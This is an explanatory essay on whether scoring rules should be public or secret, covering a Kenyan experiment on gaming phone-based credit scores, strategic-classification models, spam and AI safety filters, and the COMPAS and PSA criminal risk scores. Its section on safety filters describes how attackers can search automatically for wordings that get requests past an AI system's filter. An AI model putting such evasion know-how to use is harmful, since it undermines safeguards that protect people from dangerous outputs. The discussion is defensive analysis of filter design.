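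A simpler method is to leave out signals that are easy to fake and use those that are harder to fake, such as the age of an address, which SCHUFA uses. The online appendix to the final paper (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares the methods in simulations based on the Kenyan data. For income, the predicted error after publication was $3.876 with an updated ordinary rule, $3.602 with a rule limited to the half of the signals that were hardest to fake, and $3.591 with the robust method. The simpler method therefore achieved almost all of the robust method's improvement. It did not help for intelligence, where its error of $4.991 was slightly higher than the ordinary rule's $4.988. The robust method reduced that error to $4.975 because it could still use a little information from signals that people can fake.

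Many companies instead keep the rule secret and retrain it when people catch on. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) criticize this approach in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of the paper, because the operator learns about gaming only by making bad decisions. In an extreme case simulated in the later version, an ordinary rule's squared error rose from 0.25 on its training data to about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. Retraining moved the weight to other signals, people adjusted their behavior to match, and the next retraining moved the weight back. After a thousand rounds, the error was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400, compared with 6.86 for the robust rule.

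Retraining works better if the operator keeps all the old data. In the same simulation, the error then fell to about 10 after two retrainings and eventually settled at 7.19, close to the robust rule's result. The operator still had two disastrous rounds before the error fell.

### The measured loss

Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by the gap between the payment the score assigned each person and the payment that person should have received given their true characteristics. The table gives the root mean squared error, a typical gap that counts large mistakes more heavily.

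| Rule | Weights secret | Weights published | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all targets | $3.780 | $4.641 | 23% higher |
| Robust, all targets | $3.710 | $4.130 | 11% higher |
| Ordinary, income only | $3.549 | $3.675 | 4% higher |
| Robust, income only | $3.525 | $3.484 | 1% lower |

Across all targets, the published robust rule beat the published ordinary rule by 51 cents, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). Each income figure is based on only 74 to 90 weekly results, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

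The researchers report a 9.3% loss for the robust rule, comparing its published version with the secret ordinary rule. That is the relevant figure for an operator who runs a secret ordinary rule and is considering replacing it with a public robust one. Comparing the published and secret versions of the robust rule gives a loss of 11%, which is the effect of publication alone.

The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported losses of 23% for the ordinary rule and about 8% for the robust one. The 2023 version reported 17% and 6%. The experiment had ended before any of these versions appeared, so the differences reflect choices in the analysis. Even if one accepts the final method, the 23% has a margin of about 12 percentage points either way.

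A check in the 2026 appendix casts more doubt on the idea that publishing the weights reduced accuracy. The researchers had estimated the costs of faking partly from the same people they later tested, which might have made their method look too good. They therefore repeated the comparison without anyone the app had earlier paid to change one of the signals in the rule. The published robust rule still had a smaller error than the published ordinary rule, $4.413 against $4.682. But the ordinary rule now had a larger error when it was secret, $5.118, and the robust rule's error was almost the same when secret, $4.406.

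Björkegren and colleagues describe the results of this check as similar. They are similar for the two published rules, but the accuracy loss from publication disappears. The figures under secrecy are very imprecise, so the check is not evidence that publication improves accuracy. After this check, the robust rule's advantage is a firmer finding than the 23% loss.

The choice of targets may also have made the loss look larger than usual. The researchers picked targets partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed, and they acknowledge in the appendix that this favors rules that are sensitive to gaming. Their plan before the experiment did not include this criterion.

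The model overestimated the harm from publishing the ordinary rules. It predicted that their average error would rise to $7.777, but the actual figure was $4.641. Its prediction for the robust rules was close, at $4.018 against an actual $4.130. An operator who relied on such a model without running a trial could have rejected publication because of gaming that never happened.

### When a 23% loss matters

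Phone use only weakly predicted the characteristics the app tried to guess. Ten signals combined explained only 2.6% of the variation in income. A rule with that fit has an error just 1.3% smaller than the error from paying everyone the same average amount. If publication did raise the income rule's error by 4%, the operator would have been more accurate paying everyone the average.

A 23% increase in error cancels the benefit of any score that originally explained less than about a third of the variation. A stronger score could still be useful after the same increase. An operator deciding whether to publish therefore needs to know how much the score improves on having no score and how much publication would weaken it.

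The 23% also leaves out any benefits of publishing the weights. Björkegren and colleagues did not test whether people who saw the weights found mistakes in the rule, trusted it for better reasons or thought it fairer. A lender might accept some loss of accuracy in return for those benefits.

### Small stakes and amateur opponents

Under the published rules, weekly payments averaged $3.96 for the ordinary rule and $3.54 for the robust one. These amounts were close to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, $4.80, but far below a mortgage or the value of a successful cyberattack. Higher stakes would give people more reason to game the rule, but the model cannot reliably predict how much more. It predicts that a reward ten times as large would cause ten times the change, or 113 fewer texts a week, which is more than the 55 texts the researchers give as the typical weekly number.

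Participants also had little reason to exchange advice, because the app gave different people different offers each week. Ordinary borrowers can learn from one another, and the 2020 and 2023 versions of the paper mention about 3,000 YouTube videos containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Once a few people have worked out how to exploit a published weight, everyone else can copy them with much less effort.

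None of the participants was a professional fraudster. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who studied a phone lender's decisions for several months. Like the spammer with a hundred throwaway accounts, he used 30 SIM cards to generate different patterns of phone use. Once he had worked out the secret algorithm, he took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

People in the experiment's secret group had no such opportunity, because they had one phone and usually a week with each target. The secret group's errors in the table therefore show how well a hidden rule works against amateurs who have to guess. Against someone like the man with the SIM cards, secrecy would probably protect the rule for less time and preserve less accuracy, though publishing the weights would still save him several months of work.

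### Applying the results to safety filters

An operator of a safety filter can likewise consider how hard each signal is to manipulate. In the messaging service, a spammer can reword messages by machine for almost nothing, but has to wait for an account to age or buy an older one. Before publishing its weights, the service could pay testers to lower one signal at a time, as the Kenyan app did, and then give less weight to the signals they lowered most easily.

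The measurements would not have to be perfect. The appendix suggests that robust rules work mainly by avoiding weights that would lead to heavy gaming, even when the model's estimate of that gaming is wrong. The researchers also tried replacing their experiment with a survey that asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. Using those guesses lowered the predicted error of the published income rule from $3.876 to $3.644, most of the improvement from the full experiment, but did not help predict intelligence.

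The protection also hurts the service if most spammers never reword their messages, because the copying signal catches those spammers very well and reducing its weight lets more of them through. The Kenyan rules had little accuracy to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a filter with strong signals would lose.

The percentages should not be applied to a filter like Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gaming that filter means finding a wording that lowers the networks' outputs, and the effort required can fall sharply because one attacker can search for a wording with software and post it online. In Kenya, every participant had to make their own phone calls.

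Average error is also a poor measure for a filter meant to prevent rare but severe harm. In Kenya, a person who fooled the app received a few extra shillings, and the researchers averaged such mistakes over more than a thousand weekly results. A filter that stops 999 dangerous requests and lets one through has an excellent average, but that one answer may be enough to cause the harm. The Kenyan payments also rose gradually with each call, while a filter allows or blocks a request at a threshold, so an attacker gains nothing from a small change unless it gets the request past that threshold.

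## When secrecy protects a rule: the theory of gaming

The Kenyan participants had one phone each and a few dollars at stake. Computer scientists and economists have built mathematical models of the same kind of gaming, in which they can vary the stakes, the people and how much of the rule is public. Most of these models assume that people calculate their best move, which real people seldom do. The models still help show when hiding a rule keeps it accurate and when hiding it causes mistakes.

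### A published threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school openly rewarded owning books, parents could fill an attic with unread ones.

In the strategic classification model, an institution publishes a rule. Each person then finds the easiest change to their features that would let them pass, and makes it if passing is worth the effort. The institution expects this and picks the rule that will most accurately classify people as they were before any changes. The robust rule in Kenya applied the same idea to payments instead of pass-or-fail decisions.

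Suppose 1,000 applicants take a test, and their true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those with a true score of 60 or more are qualified. Applicants can buy extra points through coaching that teaches them nothing useful, and each is willing to buy up to 10 points to pass. If the institution announces a threshold of 60, the 100 applicants between 50 and 60 buy enough points to pass, even though they aren't qualified. If it announces 70, those applicants would need more than 10 points, so they don't buy any. The 100 applicants between 60 and 70 buy the points they need, and all the qualified applicants pass while the unqualified ones fail.

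### Who pays for the stricter threshold

The institution now makes no mistakes, but 100 of the 400 qualified people have to pay for useless coaching. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost that qualified people must bear to pass. Here, those 100 people need an average of 5 points each, so the burden is 500 ÷ 400 = 1.25 points, up from zero at a threshold of 60. Milli and colleagues prove that when looking more qualified always costs more, raising the threshold to gain accuracy against gaming also raises the burden.

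The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose coaching costs twice as much for half of the applicants, perhaps because they have to take unpaid leave to attend, so they can afford only 5 points. With the threshold at 70, the 25 qualified people in this group who score between 60 and 65 skip the coaching and fail. No single published threshold is right for both groups, because lowering it to 65 would sort this group perfectly but let 25 unqualified people from the richer group, who score between 55 and 60, pay for coaching and pass.

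Groups can differ in this way even if coaching costs everyone the same. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore asks more of creditworthy Black applicants, on average, than of creditworthy white applicants. The researchers assumed a simple cost per point and did not observe anyone trying to raise a score, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

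These burdens come from making a published rule robust to gaming. If the institution could keep a threshold of 60 completely secret and nobody changed their score, it would make no mistakes, and no qualified person would need to raise their score to pass. Secrecy works this well only as long as people do not act on their guesses about the rule.

### The price of opacity

People usually do respond. When SCHUFA's formula was secret, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention this project as evidence that secrecy leads people to guess a rule and game their guess. They define the price of opacity as

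price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess − error when people respond to the real rule.

The institution uses the same rule in both cases. A positive price means that it would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

In the version where everyone can buy up to 10 points, the institution now keeps its threshold of 70 secret, and applicants guess that it is 65. Qualified people between 60 and 65 buy only enough points to reach 65, and fail. Those between 65 and 70 think they have already passed, so they buy none and also fail. The institution turns away 100 qualified people who would have passed if they had known the threshold. It made no mistakes when the rule was public, so the price of opacity is 100 out of 1,000, or 10 percentage points.

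A more accurate guess does not necessarily help. If applicants guess 69, they are wrong about the result for only the 10 people who already score between 69 and 70. But everyone between 60 and 69 stops at 69, so the institution still rejects all 100. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants guess 72, the 20 people between 60 and 62 give up because they think the threshold is out of reach, while the rest pay for slightly more coaching than they need.

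Secrecy can change people's results by making them respond to their guess about the rule instead of the real rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that if the share of people whose results change is more than twice the published rule's error rate, secrecy makes the institution less accurate. For example, if secrecy changes the result for 20% of people and the published rule is wrong about 5%, secrecy can correct at most those 5%. It must then create new mistakes for at least 15%, so the error rate rises by at least 10 percentage points. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a rule with many errors will often fail to meet it. In some cases secrecy makes the institution more accurate, because people who guess badly happen to get the right result.

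The researchers also simulated secrecy with 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Each simulated applicant saw a sample of other people's applications and results, guessed the rule, and changed features such as card use or the number of credit inquiries. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when the samples were small and still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples, far more than a real borrower could collect from friends.

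Prosper's records included a social network, so the researchers could also show each person only the examples they might have seen among their contacts. One woman would have been approved with her real features, but only one of her contacts had been approved. She concluded that she had to change her application, and she was refused because of the change. People with few contacts were more likely to be harmed by secrecy, which adds to the unfairness that Milli and colleagues found under published rules.

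The experiment used Prosper's own risk scores as the correct answers, so it did not measure which borrowers repaid. It also tested a firm that designs a strict rule for people who know the rule, then hides it from them. A firm that could predict people's guesses about the rule would choose a different one and do better. Ghalme and colleagues argue that this ability is unrealistic, because a firm that hides its rule from users also does not know how they will react.

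Changing a secret rule makes those reactions even harder to manage. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who know only past rules, like university applicants who have seen last year's cut-off. They respond to a weighted average of earlier rules, in which each rule has a fraction γ of the weight of the one after it. When the institution corrects its rule, people therefore keep preparing for the old one. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the institution's mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9, though real institutions may do much better.

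### How a firm can gain when a signal stops working

In the models so far, none of the changes people make benefit the institution. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) adds one that does. A firm wants to hire talented candidates but cannot observe talent. It can see whether candidates have a qualification that makes anyone more productive and is easier for talented people to obtain. It can also see a trait that is only correlated with talent, which in the researchers' example is wearing glasses. Anyone could get a pair for almost nothing, but candidates don't know that glasses count unless the firm tells them.

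Suppose 40 of 50 talented candidates wear glasses, but only 10 of 50 untalented candidates do. The salary is 10. A talented worker produces 15 and an untalented one produces nothing, and the qualification adds 4 to either worker's output. Obtaining the qualification costs talented people 6 and untalented people 11.

If the rule is secret, the firm can profitably hire everyone with glasses, and nobody needs to study. A talented candidate has an 80% chance of getting the job, worth 8 on average. Studying would guarantee the job but cost 6, leaving only 4. If the firm publishes the rule, everyone puts on glasses, so glasses no longer help the firm identify talent. Talented people then have to study to stand out, and for untalented people studying costs more than the salary.

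| | Secret rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the firm hires | 40 talented, 10 untalented | 50 talented, all qualified |
| Firm's profit | 40 × 15 − 50 × 10 = 100 | 50 × 19 − 50 × 10 = 450 |
| Average gain of a talented candidate | 8 | 4 |
| Average gain of an untalented candidate | 2 | 0 |

The firm gains because disclosure destroys a signal that had let talented people avoid studying. Both groups of candidates lose. Wang and colleagues find this pattern in most, but not all, of the cases where the firm prefers disclosure. If the qualification is almost equally hard for the two groups to get and makes people much more productive, everyone may study, the firm may hire them all, and the firm and the candidates can both be better off.

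This result weakens the common assumption that disclosure hurts firms and helps the people they judge. The result depends on people having something worthwhile to invest in. The model also covers only gaming, and Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four researchers worked, notes that the study did not address other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

### Disclosing part of a rule

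An institution can also give true but partial information about its rule. In Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues' *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, people start with a probability for each rule the institution might use. The institution publishes a list of possible rules that must include the real one, and people drop any rule that isn't on the list.

One of the paper's examples, rescaled to a test out of 100, shows how much this can matter. Only people who would score 95 or more without gaming are qualified, but people will raise their scores by up to 50 points if that lets them pass. The best published threshold is 100, the highest available, yet everyone who starts above 50 will still reach it. If the original scores are spread evenly, the institution wrongly passes the 45% of people who started between 50 and 95, so it is right only 55% of the time.

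Now suppose the institution says only that the threshold is either 90 or 100, and people think there is a 90% chance that it is 90. Someone with 92 could buy 8 more points to be certain of passing, but this would cost 16% of what passing is worth and raise the chance of passing by only 10 percentage points, so the person stays at 92 and fails. Someone with 96 can be certain of passing at a cost of only 8%, so that person buys the points. The cost equals the benefit at 95. People who start below 90 go no higher than 90, and the institution gets every case right.

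Everything the institution said was true, but the method works only because people assign a 90% probability to a threshold the institution does not use. Their trust is badly calibrated, and the institution benefits from keeping it that way. The institution also needs to know what people believe, and those beliefs will change once a few applicants who scored 92 report that they failed.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on such a lucky combination of beliefs, for tests with a single score and a threshold at least as high as the true standard. Full disclosure leads to the fewest wrongful rejections, while complete secrecy never leads to more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure does. The choice therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse. A benefits office that mainly fears turning away people in need has a reason to publish its rule, while an operator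 that mainly fears letting a dangerous request through has a reason to keep it secret.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes that people are more cautious and will pay only for a change that guarantees a pass. In the original example, the institution could set the threshold at 60 but announce only that it lies between 60 and 70. Cautious applicants below 60 cannot afford enough coaching to reach 70, so they buy none and fail. Everyone above 60 passes, including poorer applicants who could not have afforded coaching, although some richer ones pay for coaching they don't need.

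An institution can be vague about the weights as well as the threshold. Hikri and Rosenfeld describe a firm that says its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. Candidates who want to be certain of passing must prepare for both, which takes little effort only for those who are already good. On artificial data that suited the idea, the best published rule was right 88.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when people knew only that the rule was one of two, and to 99.2% when it was one of three.

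More vagueness did not always improve accuracy. In a simulation with American employment records, the researchers took a rule trained for full disclosure and then published only ranges for its weights. As the ranges widened, the rule's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. When they trained the rule and the ranges together, accuracy rose and then leveled off before the ranges reached the maximum width allowed. The researchers suggest that regulators should cap how vague an institution may be and let it choose within the cap.

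### Which signals people can game

In the models, people can change a signal by spending a known amount of effort or money. Cofone and Strandburg argue that many real signals do not work this way. On their account, disclosure causes harmful gaming only if several conditions all hold. The signal must be tied loosely enough to what the operator wants to know that one can change without the other. People must be able to change the signal, and doing so must be worth the effort or money. The change must also lead to a wrong decision, rather than making the person more deserving or correcting an error.

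The next table applies these conditions to three kinds of signal.

| Condition | Fixed history, such as an account's age | Cheap behavior, such as sending rate | Wording of a request to an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely connected with the target | Yes, since most new accounts are harmless | Yes, since clubs also send in bursts | Partly, since the words also carry the request |
| People can change it | Only by waiting or using another account | Yes | Yes |
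| The change is worth its cost | Seldom | Often | Often for a determined attacker |
| The change leads to a wrong decision | Yes, if a spammer makes it | Yes for a spammer, no for the football secretary | Yes for an attacker, no for someone who clarifies a harmless question |

An operator can usually publish the weight it gives to a fixed history at little risk. Behavior that is easy to change meets all the conditions for gaming when a spammer changes it, so the operator has more reason to protect the exact weight and threshold, but it can still tell people that the behavior counts.

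The wording of a request is harder to classify. Cofone and Strandburg observe that complex machine-learning rules are difficult to game because people cannot tell which changes would help. This complexity protects a filter from ordinary users, but much less from someone who can test many requests automatically.

In a case that Cofone and Strandburg describe, plaintiffs asked a New York court for police data on stop-and-frisk searches. The police department objected that the data would reveal its methods, including where and how often officers stopped people. The same data would help the public judge whether the stops were fair. An operator who says that disclosure would allow gaming should therefore have to explain which signal people would change and how.

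### Opponents who can never qualify

Security differs from lending and hiring in ways that favor secrecy. An attacker who wants help with a weapon has no honest way to qualify, so the mechanism in the hiring model doesn't apply. Publishing the rule destroys a useful signal without leading the attacker to invest in anything better. It also doesn't matter to the operator if an attacker guesses wrongly and fails, whereas wrong guesses do harm in Ghalme and colleagues' model because qualified people make them.

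Attackers may also value success far more than ordinary people do. In the test example, a threshold of 70 works because unqualified people will raise their scores by at most 10 points. If they would raise them by 35, the institution has to publish a threshold of 95 to keep them out. That threshold also fails 250 of the 400 qualified people, because they score below 85 and can still add only 10 points.

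Other differences make secrecy less effective. Applicants in most of these models get one attempt, but an attacker can often make many. The vague threshold between 60 and 70 kept out people who would make the effort only if they were guaranteed to pass. An attacker with spare accounts doesn't need that guarantee and can just try 60. Attackers also share what they find. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's recommendations.

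Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information can leak and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. They tested their alternative on review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador. Their method accounts for how much a spammer would lose by making each change. For example, removing a link to malicious software defeats the purpose of the message, so a spammer is unlikely to do it even if the rule is public. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a small amount of gaming and their estimates of spammers' losses were partly wrong. But they accept that the analysis may show that some tasks require secrecy for good performance.

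### Secrecy as delay

Keeping a rule secret can be useful even if people are certain to work it out eventually. Suppose a spammer needs 20 days and 100 accounts at $3 each to work out the messaging service's rule, and the service changes the rule every 30 days. The spammer spends $300 a month and can use the result for 10 days instead of 30. This would deter a spammer who would earn $200 in those 10 days, but not one who would earn $10,000. The failed attempts also give the service 20 days of evidence about who is testing its filter. The service would lose both the deterrent and the evidence if it published the rule.

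Cofone and Strandburg quote a similar argument about policing that the legal scholar William Stuntz made in 2006. He wrote that most criminals are not very bright, but the most dangerous terrorists are clever and motivated, and will use whatever information they have. He thought there was "something deeply crazy" about debating police tactics in public while terrorists listened. The argument is strongest where a single successful attack does great harm, because secrecy that delays an attacker by a few weeks may allow enough time to catch them.

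Spammers can reduce this benefit by sharing the work. If twenty of them split it, each pays $15 instead of $300, and they may finish in a few days. Shao and colleagues' model suggests that frequent changes to the rule also burden honest people who adapt to it. This matters less for a spam filter, which most users never think about, than for a credit score. As a compromise, Milli and colleagues suggest that institutions that expect people to learn slowly start with the ordinary threshold and raise it gradually as knowledge of the rule spreads. Honest people then don't have to meet the strict threshold while gaming remains rare.

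Cryptographers have long held that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine, so only the key should need protection. A key is easy to replace, and knowing the design does not help anyone guess it. A filter has no real equivalent to a key, because its operator cannot choose decision weights at random. The weights have to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Someone who obtains the whole model can also test it in private for as long as they like.

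Operators can still use the principle to test a filter by showing the full rule to their own testers and measuring how much gets through. If the filter still works, secrecy is an extra layer that delays attackers, and the operator can disclose more when people need it to contest a decision. If the filter fails, it depends on a secret that may already be out without the operator knowing, because an attacker who has learned the rule has no reason to report it.

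## Pretrial and sentencing risk scores: secret and published weights

A defendant cannot remove an old conviction after learning how a court's risk score weighs it, whereas a spammer who learns a filter's weights can reword the next message. Even so, the company Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the weights of its COMPAS tool secret. COMPAS, which predicts whether people will commit new crimes, is one of the best-known risk scores in American criminal justice. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed another score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for decisions about release before trial. The PSA has a published table of points.

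### The Loomis case

The best-known ruling on a secret score is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included a COMPAS assessment rating Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

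Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. He could not check the score's accuracy without knowing how Northpointe weighed the factors, which the company called a trade secret. Earlier rulings had stopped courts from relying on reports that defendants had no chance to see or dispute.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's claim. He had seen the same assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him. He could check those answers and argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

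The court nevertheless restricted the use of the score. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every background report that includes a COMPAS assessment has to carry five warnings:

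- Northpointe has withheld how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

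These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score, but no way to tell how much to doubt it in a particular case. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who found the ruling ironic because the court relied on judges' freedom to discount the score, yet judges understand the calculation no better than the defense does. Suppose a defendant has just finished a drug treatment program, which the score does not include. A judge who knew how many points came from the defendant's age and record could better decide how far the program should offset them.

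Secret weights also make it hard to avoid counting the same facts twice. COMPAS risk scores are based largely on criminal history, which the trial judge had already considered. The judge said the score had corroborated the court's own findings, but it was not fully independent evidence, and nobody in the courtroom could tell how much it added because the weights were secret.

The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used Loomis's sex. He believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared his result with those of other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, but it did not establish which account was right. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 26, 2017.

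### A wrong answer to question 19

The Wisconsin court considered it important that Loomis could check the answers on his form. *Code of Silence*, by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler (Washington Monthly, 2017), describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a mistake on his form but still could not get his score corrected.

In July 2016 a parole board refused to release Rodríguez, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. On his form, an evaluator had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

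Since Rodríguez did not know the weights, he could not calculate how the mistake had affected his score. He compared forms with other prisoners instead. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale after an evaluator changed his answer to question 19 from "yes" to "no". This was good evidence that the question mattered, but the board could not determine from it what Rodríguez's own score should have been.

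A prison official agreed in writing that the answer on Rodríguez's assessment should be changed, but nobody gave him a new assessment. He returned to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and the board released him. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because publishing the weights would not have forced the prison to correct a mistake it had already admitted. But with the weights, Rodríguez could have calculated the right score and shown it to the board himself.

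### Reconstructing COMPAS

Researchers have had similar trouble. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out part of the formula from records in Broward County, Florida. Northpointe's guide for practitioners printed an equation for the score that predicts violent crime, with the letter *w* in place of each weight. In this equation, each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount.

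To test this, the researchers plotted people's scores against their ages and looked at the lowest score at each age. The people with those scores often had no earlier criminal history, so probably little except age affected their scores. If the guide was right, the lowest scores should have formed a straight line, but they formed a curve. The researchers estimated that aging from 20 to 30 lowers the score that predicts crime in general by 0.56, while aging from 55 to 65 lowers it by only 0.21.

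The shape of this curve affected the national debate about racial bias in COMPAS. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica concluded that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with similar records, but its analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger, so an error about age could look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Rudin and colleagues criticize that finding too, but on other grounds, because it does not depend on the straight-line assumption.

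Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction of COMPAS is also uncertain. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use, and they could not explain much of what remained after subtracting the effect of age. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. Switching to arrests gave a somewhat clearer pattern. The company also called the equation in its guide an informal description that left out technical details. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they had been right about age, and objected that practitioners and reporters could easily read a printed equation literally, as the researchers themselves had.

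Critics have also misjudged how many inputs the score uses, often writing that COMPAS relied on 137. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that most of these items identify people's needs, such as treatment, and aren't used to predict new crimes. Rudin and colleagues put the number of inputs to the violence score at no more than 26. If Northpointe had published the formula, anyone could have checked both the number of inputs and the effect of age.

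Some of the possible mistakes understated risk. Rudin and colleagues found several people with long or serious criminal records who had received the lowest risk score, 1. One man's history included cocaine trafficking and felony battery. The researchers suspected wrong or missing inputs, but without the formula they could not rule out that COMPAS had scored these people as Northpointe intended.

### Calculating a published score

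The PSA produces separate results for three outcomes: missing a court hearing ("failure to appear"), a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for all nine factors. Four of them count toward the failure-to-appear score.

Leon is a fictional 30-year-old arrested for shoplifting. He has one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanor (a minor crime), and court records list two warrants for missed hearings in the past two years. The table shows his score as a court official first calculates it and after his lawyer checks the records.

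| Factor | Possible points | First calculation | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 0 or 1 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Earlier conviction | 0 or 1 | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 0, 2 or 4 | Two: 4 | None: 0 |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 0 or 1 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| Raw total | 0–7 | 5 | 1 |
| Scaled score | 1–6 | 5 | 2 |

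The last row comes from a second published table. Raw totals of 0, 1 and 2 become scaled scores of 1, 2 and 3. A total of 3 or 4 becomes 4, a total of 5 or 6 becomes 5, and a total of 7 becomes 6.

Leon's lawyer finds that Leon was in jail in a neighboring county on the day of the first missed hearing. The second was about a breach of probation, after a court had already sentenced him. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) tells officials not to count missed hearings of either kind. Removing one lowers the raw total to 3 and the scaled score to 4. Removing both lowers the scaled score to 2. It also lowers his score for a new arrest from 3 to 2, because that score counts missed hearings too.

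The lawyer can also tell which mistakes are not worth pursuing. For example, a correction that lowered the raw total from 4 to 3 would leave the scaled score at 4. Rodríguez could not make this calculation for question 19.

A lawyer needs the defendant's inputs as well as the points table. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to include the results for all nine factors in every report. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers hosts a copy of the table, *PSA Scoring Grids*, where its members can easily find it.

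Some facts that help a defendant do not change the score. If Leon had missed a hearing, the PSA would count it even if he had been in the hospital or there were no record that he had received the summons. But his lawyer could show the judge exactly how many points came from that hearing and explain why they were misleading.

To predict what will happen to Leon, his lawyer needs both the points and the local Release Conditions Matrix, the policy each jurisdiction writes to match scores to conditions of release. The points do not show how likely he is to miss a hearing. The Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) compared scores with what happened after arrests in that county between 2016 and 2020. It found weak evidence that equal steps on the failure-to-appear scale corresponded to unequal increases in missed hearings. A fall of three steps may therefore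 mean a larger or smaller change in risk than it appears to.

Publishing the table does not prevent input errors either. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone entered too short a criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The defendant was released and killed a bystander before his trial. Defense lawyers have no reason to report a mistake that makes their client look safer, so prosecutors or court staff also have to check the inputs.

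### Gaming and trade secrets

Leon can do little to game the PSA. It uses official records and nothing he says in an interview. He cannot change his age or undo his conviction, so most of the signals don't meet Cofone and Strandburg's condition for gaming, which is that people can change them. He can attend his future hearings, which is what the court wants.

COMPAS is a little easier to game because it relies partly on people's own answers to questions, such as how hard it is for them to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Knowing the weights might help someone decide where to lie, but people can often guess which answer looks better. Northpointe could also publish the weights for criminal history and withhold those for self-reported answers.

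In the Loomis case, the company that made COMPAS withheld its weights as a trade secret. The usual argument for trade secrecy is that companies will not invest in new tools if competitors can copy them. Rudin and colleagues think it reasonable to protect a company's investment, but argue that courts do not need secret formulas to get good predictions, because simple rules based on age and past crimes predict new offenses about as accurately as COMPAS.

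Northpointe has also argued that every agency using its tools already has full access to the tools' variables, logic and scoring. An agency's access does not help someone like Rodríguez, who is the person being scored.

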